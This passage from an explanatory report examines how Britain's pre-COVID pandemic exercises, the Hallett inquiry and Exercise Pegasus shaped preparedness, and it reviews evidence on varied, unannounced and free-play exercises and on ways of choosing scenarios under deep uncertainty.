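In Winter Willow, officials again practised for influenza. For the inquiry, Clare Bambra and Sir Michael Marmot, experts on health inequality, later examined material from Winter Willow and 11 other exercises and found that none of it mentioned the particular needs of vulnerable people. A larger or more realistic exercise would not necessarily have covered those needs, because organisers have to write them into the scenario or invite people who know about them.

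The 2009 swine flu pandemic tested the influenza plans, but the virus was mild. Hine judged the response proportionate and effective, but thought a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Seven years later, participants in Cygnus were still relying on memories of swine flu instead of consulting the plans. A real emergency can mislead people in the same way as a badly chosen exercise, and they may trust it more.

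In the Ebola exercise, staff at the four hospitals were confident that each hospital could treat one patient but raised serious concerns about treating several at once. The government set up its programme for dangerous infections soon afterwards. The real Ebola response had gone well, with airport screening, three British cases and no onward spread. Hallett counts both as successes for small outbreaks, but notes that nobody adequately considered what would happen if such a disease became an epidemic.

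Alice came closest to covering the measures governments used in 2020. Its participants discussed whether to isolate people who had been near a patient but had no symptoms, whether to make isolation compulsory, and whether to use hotels for it. They asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including developing a test with a plan to expand its use, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the benefits and drawbacks of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

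Cygnus was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days and four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Participants concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but this would require much more support from care services. However, the organisers started the exercise in the seventh week of the pandemic, which built in the strategy's main assumption that the virus could not be stopped and gave participants no chance to practise stopping it early.

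### Whether influenza was the wrong choice

COVID-19 had features of both scenarios. It spread widely, like the imagined influenza, but it was a new coronavirus with no vaccine or proven treatment. No British exercise had combined a new infection of this kind with a national epidemic, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that influenza had proved "an imperfect model for Covid-19".

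Hallett rejected the claim, made by several government bodies, that the pandemic was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The record supports her. The World Health Organization had listed SARS and MERS among its research priorities in 2017, and added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection, in 2018. But she was writing with hindsight. Experts throughout the Western world had ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and it is still a serious one. A planner in 2019 could have justified planning for several other scenarios about as well as for a coronavirus pandemic.

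Rehearsing for SARS instead of influenza might also have led to new mistakes. Influenza was a better guide than SARS to infection without symptoms, which is common in influenza and COVID-19 but was rare in SARS. Officials who had rehearsed a nationwide SARS epidemic might have relied too much on temperature checks and on finding people who felt ill.

Britain was not ready for influenza either, which is a more serious problem for the "wrong pandemic" explanation. Cygnus showed this three years before COVID-19, using the scenario that planners had chosen. Choosing a different virus would not have added staff to care homes. Planners would have gained more by adding a scenario in which a virus could kill hundreds of thousands of people but a fast response could still contain it.

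### Lessons that officials did not act on

Officials' handling of the 12 actions from Exercise Alice is the clearest evidence that they failed to learn from exercises. The health department was supposed to assign each action to someone but did not. It never produced the briefing on South Korea or the plan for quarantine, and it paused separate work on quarantine in East Asia to save staff time. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a better understanding of Asian countries' responses might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

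Few people outside central government could have taken up the work. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing that quarantine might be important would have changed local planning. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships in which local services plan for emergencies, took part in Cygnus, and private care home providers could not learn from its findings.

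Cygnus at least led to an organised programme. In March 2017 the government created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which produced a draft emergency law and did some of the planned work on managing large numbers of deaths. But the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for the possibility of leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 the government had not completed 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

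The preparations for Brexit also helped in some ways. Ministers said that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, and officials had learned more about the supply of medicines. These general capabilities were useful in an emergency that nobody had in mind when creating them, but they did not make up for the unfinished plans for care homes.

Completing every action would have left Britain better prepared, but probably still without mass testing. Alice's participants had asked for a plan to expand testing after an exercise with 50 cases, and most of the lessons from Cygnus were about managing an epidemic that had already spread. Someone needed to consider the two exercises together and ask how to stop a virus like the one in Alice from causing an epidemic like the one in Cygnus. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England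 did.

### The assumption that nobody could stop the spread

Hancock told the inquiry that the strategy was a plan for dealing with a pandemic's disastrous effects instead of preventing them, and that this was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, although he had been responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed. In Whitty's view, officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but they also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

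The 2011 strategy aimed mainly to manage the sick and the dead. Hallett found that it did not adequately consider either mitigation or suppression. She uses "mitigation" for measures that delay and reduce the peak of an epidemic, and "suppression" for measures strong enough to reverse its growth. People often describe the strategy as choosing mitigation over containment, which is therefore too generous.

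The work that followed Cygnus helps to distinguish this explanation from a shortage of staff. In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. The readiness board's work plan two months later covered hospital care, social care, deaths, staff absence, legislation and communication, but none of the three items the ministers had agreed. Preparations for a no-deal Brexit cannot explain the omission, because they did not take up much of the board's time until 2018.

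A staff shortage can explain why the board did not finish its work on social care, but the assumption that the virus would spread anyway better explains why it never planned to stop transmission. The evidence is indirect, because the work plan does not give the board's reasons. The board was also short of resources by August 2017, and its members may have chosen the tasks they knew how to do.

Officials had already heard the criticism in 2013, when Sir Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments used the national risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but less consistently for preventing them. He repeated the point twice in 2014, and later told the inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". The failure to follow up lessons therefore helped the assumption to survive.

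The assumption about spread accounts for more than the other two explanations. It explains why planners did not want mass testing for influenza, why Cygnus started so late, and why ministers' requests disappeared from the work plan. The choice of influenza made the assumption easier to accept, and because follow-up was poor, no one corrected it. But an official who abandoned the assumption in 2017 would still have needed money, laboratories and several years to build a testing system.

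### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a large outbreak of MERS in 2015, after an infected traveller returned from the Middle East and the virus spread through hospitals. The country then added spare isolation beds, rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected cases of COVID-19 in January 2020 and soon began to identify and isolate people who might be contagious. Wormald thought the main difference from Britain was that South Korea could contain a much larger outbreak.

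The comparison is tempting because British officials had studied the same disease in Alice less than a year after the Korean outbreak began. They identified testing and quarantine as important, and South Korea invested in both. The comparison also suggests that preparing for one specific disease can help with another, if the preparations are things like laboratories and isolation rooms, which are useful against both.

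This comparison does not show how much a country could have gained from exercises alone, however. South Korea had experienced a real outbreak, which probably made politicians more willing to spend money and the public more willing to accept quarantine. The two countries also differ in their laws, health systems and politics, any of which could have affected the result. Hallett chose South Korea as an example after it had done well, and her account of its reforms relies largely on a written statement by Hunt. Taiwan's case has a similar limitation. It expanded testing and quarantine quickly, but it had experienced SARS and also restricted international travel early.

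### What Britain changed

Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given similar advice in 2021, and had also advised against prioritising risks mainly by likelihood, because it is often hard to estimate. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat until August 2020, had objected that several pandemic scenarios would take too many resources and that her staff lacked the capacity. Her objection was fair for a small team, although the government later put its COVID-19 spending at more than £376 billion. By 2022 the national assessment included more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging infections.

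Senior officials also changed their view of what a scenario is for. Wormald said his department had relied too much on plans and now thought more about flexible capabilities it could combine to suit the disease. Vallance told the inquiry that nobody could prepare a specific response for every possibility, but that some generic capabilities were important in all of them. They meant technical capabilities as well as coordination, the usual focus of all-hazards planning. A laboratory that can switch to a new virus is a technical capability, and it would be of little use in a flood.

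Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the first outbreak through to several waves over a number of years. She wanted outside experts to challenge the design, and governments to publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six.

The government held its next national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes it as the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, with every government department and the devolved governments taking part. The organisers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Participants practised responding to the virus's emergence on 18 September, containing it on 9 October and mitigating its effects on 30 October.

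Pegasus corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus by starting at the beginning of the outbreak and giving containment its own day. The choice of virus also made it harder for participants to rely on influenza plans or memories of COVID-19. But the organisers had scheduled mitigation for the third day, so containment presumably had to fail however well participants did on the second. An alternative third day for a contained outbreak would have tested whether officials knew when to lift restrictions.

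The Department of Health and Social Care expects the lessons from Pegasus to apply to a range of diseases and modes of transmission. This prediction is plausible for decisions about schools or borders, and officials could test it by running an exercise on a different disease with some of the same participants and checking whether they avoid the mistakes they made in Pegasus.

The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March 2026 and drew on early findings from Pegasus. It commits the government to improving capabilities in England by 2030, but leaves operational details to other documents. According to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, officials are writing a response plan that covers different routes of transmission, starting with respiratory disease. The government has not adopted all the inquiry's advice.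 Hallett wanted it to stop putting a single department in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of government, but a minister confirmed in December 2025 that the health department still leads on pandemics, as Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025) records.

A fourth phase of Pegasus, on recovery, was due in summer 2026, according to a ministerial answer in the House of Lords published by Westminster Brief. The government scheduled the full report for winter 2026, about a year after the first three phases. Officials can argue that the three-month deadline starts only when the recovery phase ends, but local planners who want to correct mistakes made in autumn 2025 have had to rely on the early findings in the strategy.

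## Varied and unannounced practice

The organisers of Exercise Pegasus invented a virus so that British officials could not rely on their influenza plans. An organisation can go further by changing the event in every exercise and telling participants as little as possible beforehand. Each scenario still has its own technical problems, which a purely generic exercise would leave out. But no scenario comes up often enough for participants to memorise it, so they have to work out what is happening each time.

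### Why variety should help

Suppose a duty officer in the river city rehearses ten floods, and each begins with a call from the same gauge station. She learns to send the alert when that call comes. If some of the exercises begin with a farmer's phone call, a burst water main or an email from a dam engineer, all they have in common is that water will reach houses before people can leave. Psychologists expect her to notice this common feature, because everything else changes, and to act on it when a warning comes from somewhere new. Repeating one case instead builds a fixed response, which is quicker and works well as long as the real event begins the same way.

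Mixing different kinds of emergency should also help responders choose between plans. If they know that an exercise will simulate a flood, they can open the flood plan before they understand the incoming message, but if it might be a chemical leak, they have to read the message first.

Varied practice slows progress at the start. People who have to diagnose a problem before acting take longer and make more mistakes than people who already know what it is. An organisation that judges its exercises by how smoothly they run may therefore give up on varied practice while its staff are learning from it.

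In aviation, the case for variety also rests on the number of things that can go wrong. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if this happens, do that" checklists will eventually not be enough, because automated aircraft can be in too many states for anyone to list. They found the research too uneven to combine the studies' results into one estimate through a formal meta-analysis.

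### What happened when researchers surprised pilots

Flight simulators let researchers put many people through the same emergency, which is almost impossible with cities or ministries. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a study published in 2013. The pilots first faced emergencies presented as in training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Geven concluded that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its different forms, and that routine drills leave this out.

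The study shows that skill in a familiar drill can be a poor predictor of skill in an unfamiliar emergency. The researchers did not train anyone, so the study is not evidence that different training would have helped. They also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of surprise more carefully in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They taught 20 airline pilots the recommended way to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and had them practise. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. To surprise each pilot, the researchers pretended that the next part of the experiment was about spatial disorientation, asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, and started the stall while he was looking away from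 the instruments.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots correctly began by pushing the nose down when they expected the stall, but only six did so when it surprised them. When surprised, the pilots also did worse on the three other steps of the procedure that the researchers scored, and none followed more of the procedure than when warned. However, all recovered safely, and many had made mistakes even with a warning, so more thorough training might have protected them. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* found a similar weakness in airline pilots, fewer than a quarter of whom strictly followed the procedure from their briefing when a stall surprised them.

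Experience may not be enough to prevent surprise from impairing performance. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, tested university students and pilots on engine failures and stalls. Both groups did worse when the event was unexpected, and performance did not differ significantly between students, less experienced pilots and commercial pilots.

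### Comparing predictable and varied training

Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots learned to fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type few of them had much experience with. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side, and below about 80 knots the pilot can no longer correct this with the control surfaces. The pilots practised for about half an hour, in 14 short runs. The researchers split them into two groups and gave each the same number of engine and rudder failures, but arranged the failures differently.

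| | Predictable group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew before a new problem | Which fault was coming and how to respond | Only that something would go wrong |
| Order of the problems | All runs of one kind together | Kinds alternated |
| Details, such as when the fault occurred | Mostly identical | Different on nearly every run |
| Landed on the runway in the final test | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
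| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | None |

During practice, the varied group generally took longer to identify the faults. The final test combined problems that the pilots had met only separately. One engine gradually lost power soon after the start, and later the rudder became much less effective. Nobody had practised landing in this condition. A pilot who understood the problem could keep the speed up during the landing, or descend more steeply with little power. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost control, which made the loss of control worse.

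The difference in landings is very large, and with ten pilots in each group it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the varied group received less information and more variety, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The variety was also narrow, since the pilots learned the same lesson about uneven thrust in every run.

In a control test in the same experiment, the airspeed indicator began to give a false reading after take-off, a problem that neither group had practised. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Overall, varied practice helped pilots apply a principle in a new situation, but there was no clear evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. By analogy, varied flood exercises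 might prepare a city for an unusual flood but do little to prepare it for a cyberattack, unless they also covered something the two events share, such as finding out who has the authority to act.

The experiment tested pilots individually, shortly after they had practised. A government department has to retain lessons for years while its staff change jobs, and its mistakes often happen between teams. It also practises far less often. If a country held one national exercise every three years, the minimum Hallett recommended, its fourteenth exercise would come 39 years after its first. Planners who want variety therefore need many small exercises, such as hour-long tabletops, in addition to the large ones.

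### Starting without notice

Most exercises are announced in advance, so participants arrive rested, with their plans open. A no-notice exercise tests how the organisation performs on an ordinary day, including whether staff answer the phone.

*Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness* describes tools for running unannounced hospital exercises, developed by the American research organisation RAND for the US health department. The hospital agrees to a particular week, but only one member of staff knows the day and time. Two of the four outside assessors go to the hospital's command centre to watch staff set it up. The other two walk into the emergency department and announce that a bomb has gone off nearby. Every 15 minutes they hand over a list of new patients. To free a space, staff must name a bed elsewhere in the hospital precisely enough for a porter to find it. No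 patients move, and the exercise ends after 75 minutes.

The designers tried versions of the exercise in seven hospitals and nearly always found poor communication between the emergency department and the hospital's command centre. The command centre rarely knew how many patients had arrived, and emergency staff often felt they were on their own. This coordination problem would matter after an earthquake too. The exercise exposed it because staff had to find actual beds instead of just saying they would.

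Several other hospitals declined to take part because they worried about disrupting care. The designers responded by letting the exercise run with as few as two people in the emergency department. This takes less staff time, but the result then depends heavily on who is on duty. A no-notice exercise also loses most of its value if staff learn the date in advance. Even if the timing surprises them, the event itself may not be unfamiliar, since most large hospitals already have a plan for a bombing.

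### Taking away what the plan depends on

Organisers can also let participants begin with their usual plan and then disable part of it. In the river city, they might use an inject to report that the school chosen as a shelter is under water. Staff will be stuck unless they know why planners chose the school and can look for another building with heating, toilets and a road above the flood.

Disabling parts of a plan during an exercise fails if organisers choose only parts with a convenient backup. A city with a spare generator will do well in an exercise about a power cut, but learn little. Organisers can also disable so much that participants decide the scenario is unfair and stop trying. They can avoid both problems by asking staff beforehand which parts of the plan would be hardest to do without, and disabling one of those.

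Removing a person works similarly. An hour into the exercise, the facilitator tells the duty officer that she has fallen ill and must leave. Her deputy then has to find out what she has promised, to whom, and which requests are still waiting. Quarantelli saw replacements struggle with this when exhausted officials collapsed during disasters. Staying in the next room and answering questions would spoil the test, but by leaving she misses the rest of her own practice. Senior officials may also exempt themselves from removal, although their absence could reveal the most.

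### Free play and Millennium Challenge 2002

In free play, an opposing team tries to win and can use its resources as it likes. This tests whether a plan works against someone looking for its weaknesses, which a list of injects written in advance cannot do as well. Free play matters most for threats that involve an opponent, such as terrorism, war or a cyberattack.

The US military promised something close to free play in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost $250 million. More than 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations in July and August of that year, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new way of fighting that relied on superior information. The scenario was set in 2007, and the American side, Blue, faced a fictional Gulf country called Red.

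Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper of the Marines, who played Red's military commander, described the exercise in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of the document only after a request that took eleven years, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Van Riper expected Blue to intercept electronic messages, so Red used couriers for its most sensitive orders and flashing lights to direct aircraft. The exercise's controllers assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed parts of its network. They needed detailed briefings to understand that it would not.

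Blue then gave Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper saw no alternative to striking first, and attacked Blue's fleet with aircraft, ships and missiles. A retired Navy officer who assessed the damage judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. He later removed one cruiser from his count because a simulation error had prevented Blue from shooting down some of the missiles. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

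Restoring the fleet was defensible, since thousands of people would otherwise have had little to do for the rest of the exercise. The later restrictions are harder to justify in a test. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to his chief of staff, because Red's forces had to be positioned to match live events already scheduled. Controllers made Red turn on its air defence radars so that Blue could strike them, and planned to switch off any that survived. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. They also scripted the Red commander's location for every day until his planned death on 9 August.

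Some restrictions had practical causes. Red could not start attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the organisers lacked staff for a full night shift. The organisers also refused to let terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft, partly because the computer that tracked Blue's deployment had too little memory to recalculate it.

Van Riper concluded that Millennium Challenge could count as training in new procedures but could not show that the new way of fighting worked. Joint Forces Command called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's ideas to date. Van Riper was not neutral, because he had lost control of his own side, and he acknowledged that his evaluations were subjective. But he reproduced the controllers' messages, which support his account of the scripting.

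The organisers had combined an experiment, in which Red had to be able to win, with live training that had to happen on fixed dates. They could have let Red and Blue fight freely on computers first, recorded the result, and then run the live training from a script. Organisers of a civil exercise face the same conflict if ministers have agreed to attend on the third day, and they can deal with it the same way.

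### Ambiguous signals and overlapping crises

In *What Joint Exercises Assume About How Crises Behave*, published in October 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, Prathap Latchmanan argues that exercises involving several armed services assume crises come one at a time, can be recognised, and end on schedule. He thinks compounded crises break all three assumptions, and that the military's reports on its own readiness cannot reveal the problem. Civil exercises often make the same assumptions. Pegasus, for example, had one virus and a fixed date for each phase.

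To make a crisis harder to recognise, organisers can begin with reports that fit two explanations and later send one that contradicts the likelier explanation. This tests whether participants keep checking their first guess, as the police in Manchester needed to do after declaring that gunmen might be at large. However, participants know they are in an exercise, and the guest list can give away the threat. If three epidemiologists have been invited, participants are unlikely to mistake the first patients for food poisoning cases. Participants also know that every odd report matters, whereas in daily work most odd reports mean nothing. Organisers should therefore include some false alarms, or staff may learn to declare an emergency at the first strange sign.

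Exercises with overlapping crises test how an organisation divides people and supplies that it needs in two places. A city might pass a flood exercise in March and a cyberattack exercise in June and report that it is ready for both, even though the same 40 people staffed each response. Running the two exercises together would reveal this problem, but only if both responses had to draw on the same people and supplies.

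The end time is the easiest part of an exercise to vary. Participants who know the exercise stops at four can commit every bus by three and work without a break. If they don't know when it will stop, they have to hold some buses in reserve and prepare a second shift.

### Repeated exercises and measured performance

Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, examined whether hospitals with more practice do better. They ran a statewide tabletop exercise in the US on a hazardous materials leak and scored each hospital's performance. Hospitals that had done at least three exercises in the previous three years performed significantly better than the rest. Performance was not significantly related to a hospital's size, its teaching status, the training its staff had attended, or their years of experience in preparedness.

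This is encouraging for organisations that exercise often, but it provides little evidence about variety. According to the abstract of *Impact of emergency preparedness exercise on performance*, the researchers counted earlier exercises on hazardous materials, the subject of the test. The hospitals may have improved by repeating one kind of event. The study also compared hospitals at a single time instead of assigning some of them extra practice, so well-run hospitals may hold more exercises and score higher for other reasons.

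In the Swiss study *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four hospital pharmacies each held two exercises at least four months apart. They completed 69 per cent of the expected actions in the first and 84 per cent in the second, and the time needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The scenarios were a road accident and a terrorist attack, each with about fifty casualties. For a pharmacy these are nearly the same event, because both call for large amounts of similar drugs at short notice. The study had no comparison group. Three of the pharmacies wrote their first disaster plans after the initial exercise, which may explain much of the improvement.

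All of these scores come from exercises, and people can get better at exercises without getting better at emergencies. Staff who have attended five tabletops know that the facilitator will ask about communication with the public, and they have an answer ready. In a tabletop, they can say they would call the regional laboratory and assume the call gets through at once, but in an epidemic the line may be busy for an hour. *Hospital incident command system (HICS) performance in Iran*, which scored hospitals' decisions in tabletop exercises, acknowledges that its cut-offs between good and poor performance were arbitrary. The study could use only one scenario at each hospital, so it could not show whether a hospital that did well on one hazard would do well on another.

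Evidence from real emergencies is rare because researchers cannot predict where one will happen. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examines a terrorist attack that happened within two months of exercises for health staff. Responders said the exercises had revealed some basic problems, which they fixed before the attack. One group said this let them concentrate on getting blood to patients, and believed it had saved lives. The responders were judging their own work, and the study cannot show what would have happened without the exercises. The short interval also helped, because staff still remembered what they had practised and their fixes were still in place.

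## Choosing scenarios when their probabilities are unknown

An organisation that varies its exercises must still choose which events to include. Setting priorities by risk, as FEMA advises, works badly under deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the possible events are, or how to value the outcomes.

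Lempert and colleagues developed their approach at RAND, where the defence analyst Paul Davis worked on the related problem of choosing military forces for unknown wars. Both approaches use scenarios to test a programme. An unlikely scenario can still be a useful test, just as an engineer can test a bridge by loading it with more lorries than will ever cross it at once. Planners can do much of the testing on paper, so they can check a programme against hundreds of scenarios and rehearse only a few.

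### Planning for more than one imagined war

For nearly four decades, the Pentagon planned its forces mainly around one or two detailed scenarios. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) calls this a trick that worked reasonably well during the Cold War because the Soviet Union was a large and varied threat. In the 1990s, planners replaced the Soviet Union with two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea. They assumed larger enemy forces than either country seemed likely to have, and thought this made the scenarios hard enough to cover everything else.

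Davis argues that these scenarios were demanding in some ways and easy in others. An enemy that assembles a huge army gives warning, and American planners could count on well-stocked bases nearby. A smaller attack without warning might be harder to stop. Similarly, an exercise with 10,000 casualties can be too easy if it starts at ten on a Tuesday morning, with every hospital fully staffed.

Davis recommends capabilities-based planning, in which planners facing uncertainty choose capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a limited budget. Planners still begin with a list of possible conflicts. They vary the details of each one, such as warning time, allies, terrain and the enemy's strategy, to see under which conditions a proposed force would succeed or fail.

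For example, Davis and his colleagues studied how well aircraft and missiles could stop an invading army within 100 kilometres. They varied the army's speed, the number of armoured vehicles the defenders had to destroy, and the time they needed to suppress enemy air defences. An army moving at 70 kilometres a day covers 100 kilometres in less than a day and a half. If the defenders need five days to suppress the air defences, they fail even against an army moving at 35 kilometres a day, because it will have advanced 175 kilometres before they start attacking it. How quickly the defenders can act matters much more here than which country invades. Civil exercise planners might likewise learn more by varying the warning time than by replacing a flood with a chemical leak.

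Davis still wants concrete scenarios, because people think harder and more creatively about a problem that seems real. His example is a helicopter designer, who is more likely to allow for mountains and dust that erodes the blades after considering where crews might fly. The National Academies agreed in *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) that earlier defence planning had suffered more from relying on single scenarios than from considering particular threats.

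### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Lempert and colleagues call their method robust decision making. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. They measure this with regret:

regret of a plan in a given future = best score that any available plan achieves there − the plan's own score

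The method has five main steps:

1. Analysts write down the available actions, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the measures of success, and how all of these might be related.
2. They use a computer to generate hundreds or even millions of futures and score each plan in them.
3. They choose a plan with low regret in most futures and search for futures in which it fails.
4. They change the plan to deal with these failures and test it again.
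5. When they can't improve it further, they calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One plan held emissions per unit of output steady after 2010, whatever the cost. It looked good until a computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the plan ruined their economies. They then considered a plan that relaxed the target if meeting it cost more than 1 per cent of a region's output.

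The new plan did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. The researchers calculated that policymakers should abandon it only if they thought each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 futures would then have a combined probability of a little under 20 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if all the futures were equally likely. Colleagues at RAND suggested surprises that might defeat the plan, including a sudden advance in technology. With that advance included, a ratio of five, rather than nearly ten, was enough to justify a different choice.

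This final step is useful because policymakers who disagree about the exact probability of a disaster may still agree that it is below a fifth. But the calculation is only as reliable as its model, and Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was too simple for real policy advice. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) later applied the method to choosing munitions and found one strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures.

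Exercise planners have more trouble with the second step. A defence analyst can estimate how many vehicles an aircraft destroys per day, but researchers have seldom managed to link preparations for an emergency to fewer deaths. Planners therefore have to score exercise programmes largely by judgement.

### Fifteen scenarios for the United States

Lempert and colleagues warn that their method is most likely to go wrong when the futures it considers are not diverse enough. They would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one. The US government faced this problem when it applied capabilities-based planning to disasters.

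The government's Homeland Security Council drew up the 15 National Planning Scenarios. Three were natural disasters: an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The other 12 were attacks: four chemical, four biological, and one each nuclear, radiological, explosive and cyber. The council left out industrial and transport accidents, as well as floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. It thought responders already had well-tested ways to handle such events, or that the 15 scenarios covered the necessary capabilities. Officials told GAO they had considered the consequences of events instead of their probabilities because attacks were so hard to predict. They also said the scenarios were not forecasts and did not need ranking.

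The Department of Homeland Security used the scenarios to list more than 1,600 tasks, then reduced these to about 300 critical tasks and grouped them into the 36 capabilities on its Target Capabilities List. The scenarios also became the basis for a national exercise programme, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*. A gap in the scenarios could therefore affect what agencies bought and what they rehearsed.

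*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of how governments could prepare for AI emergencies, argues that the 12 terrorism scenarios skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. GAO's analysis suggests that the effect was smaller than one might expect. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all hazards, while five concerned preventing attacks and one concerned protecting infrastructure. Homeland Security officials also estimated that about 80 per cent of the necessary tasks would arise in any scenario.

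A biased set of scenarios can therefore still produce a fairly general list of capabilities. But GAO's count probably understates the bias, because GAO classified bomb response and decontamination after an attack with weapons of mass destruction as all-hazards capabilities. The names of the capabilities also give a city little idea of how much of each it needs. "Mass care" might mean sheltering 500 people for a night after a bombing, or 50,000 people for months after a hurricane.

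The emphasis on terrorism was clearer in the department's spending. State officials and local responders told GAO that federal grants focused too heavily on terrorism, and many tried to buy equipment they could also use in the emergencies they saw more often. One of the 15 scenarios was a major hurricane, so this emphasis does not show that the scenarios caused the failures in New Orleans.

In 2006 Congress authorised FEMA's administrator to develop scenarios that reflect the relative risks of all hazards, including natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters, according to the U.S. Code. This corrects the omission of floods but helps less with new kinds of attack.

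### Choosing the features before the scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues think that some bias may be unavoidable and that planners should at least make it visible. They recommend choosing a few features in advance, giving each two possible values, and writing a scenario for every combination. Three features would give eight scenarios.

The river city could ask whether an event comes with a warning, whether someone is causing it deliberately, and whether it affects one place or the whole region:

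| Warning? | Deliberate? | Area | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One place | The river will flood a neighbourhood tomorrow |
| Yes | No | Region | A new disease is spreading in nearby countries |
| Yes | Yes | One place | A caller says there is a bomb in the stadium |
| Yes | Yes | Region | Criminals threaten to shut down every hospital's computers at midnight |
| No | No | One place | Gas explodes under a shopping street |
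| No | No | Region | An earthquake strikes |
| No | Yes | One place | A bomb explodes in the railway station |
| No | Yes | Region | Attackers cut off the electricity |

If the Homeland Security Council had used the second feature in this way, half of its scenarios would have been natural disasters or accidents. British officials might also have found the scenario missing from their pandemic planning if they had used severity and the chance of containment as features. But someone would have had to think of using containment as a feature, which is much easier in hindsight.

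Eight large exercises may be more than a city can afford. It could rehearse only the flood, the threat to hospital computers, the earthquake and the railway bombing, and still cover every combination of any two features. For example, these four include deliberate and accidental events, each with and without warning. They would miss problems that appear only when three features coincide, such as those caused by an attack that strikes the whole region without warning. The city could discuss the other four scenarios in short tabletop exercises.

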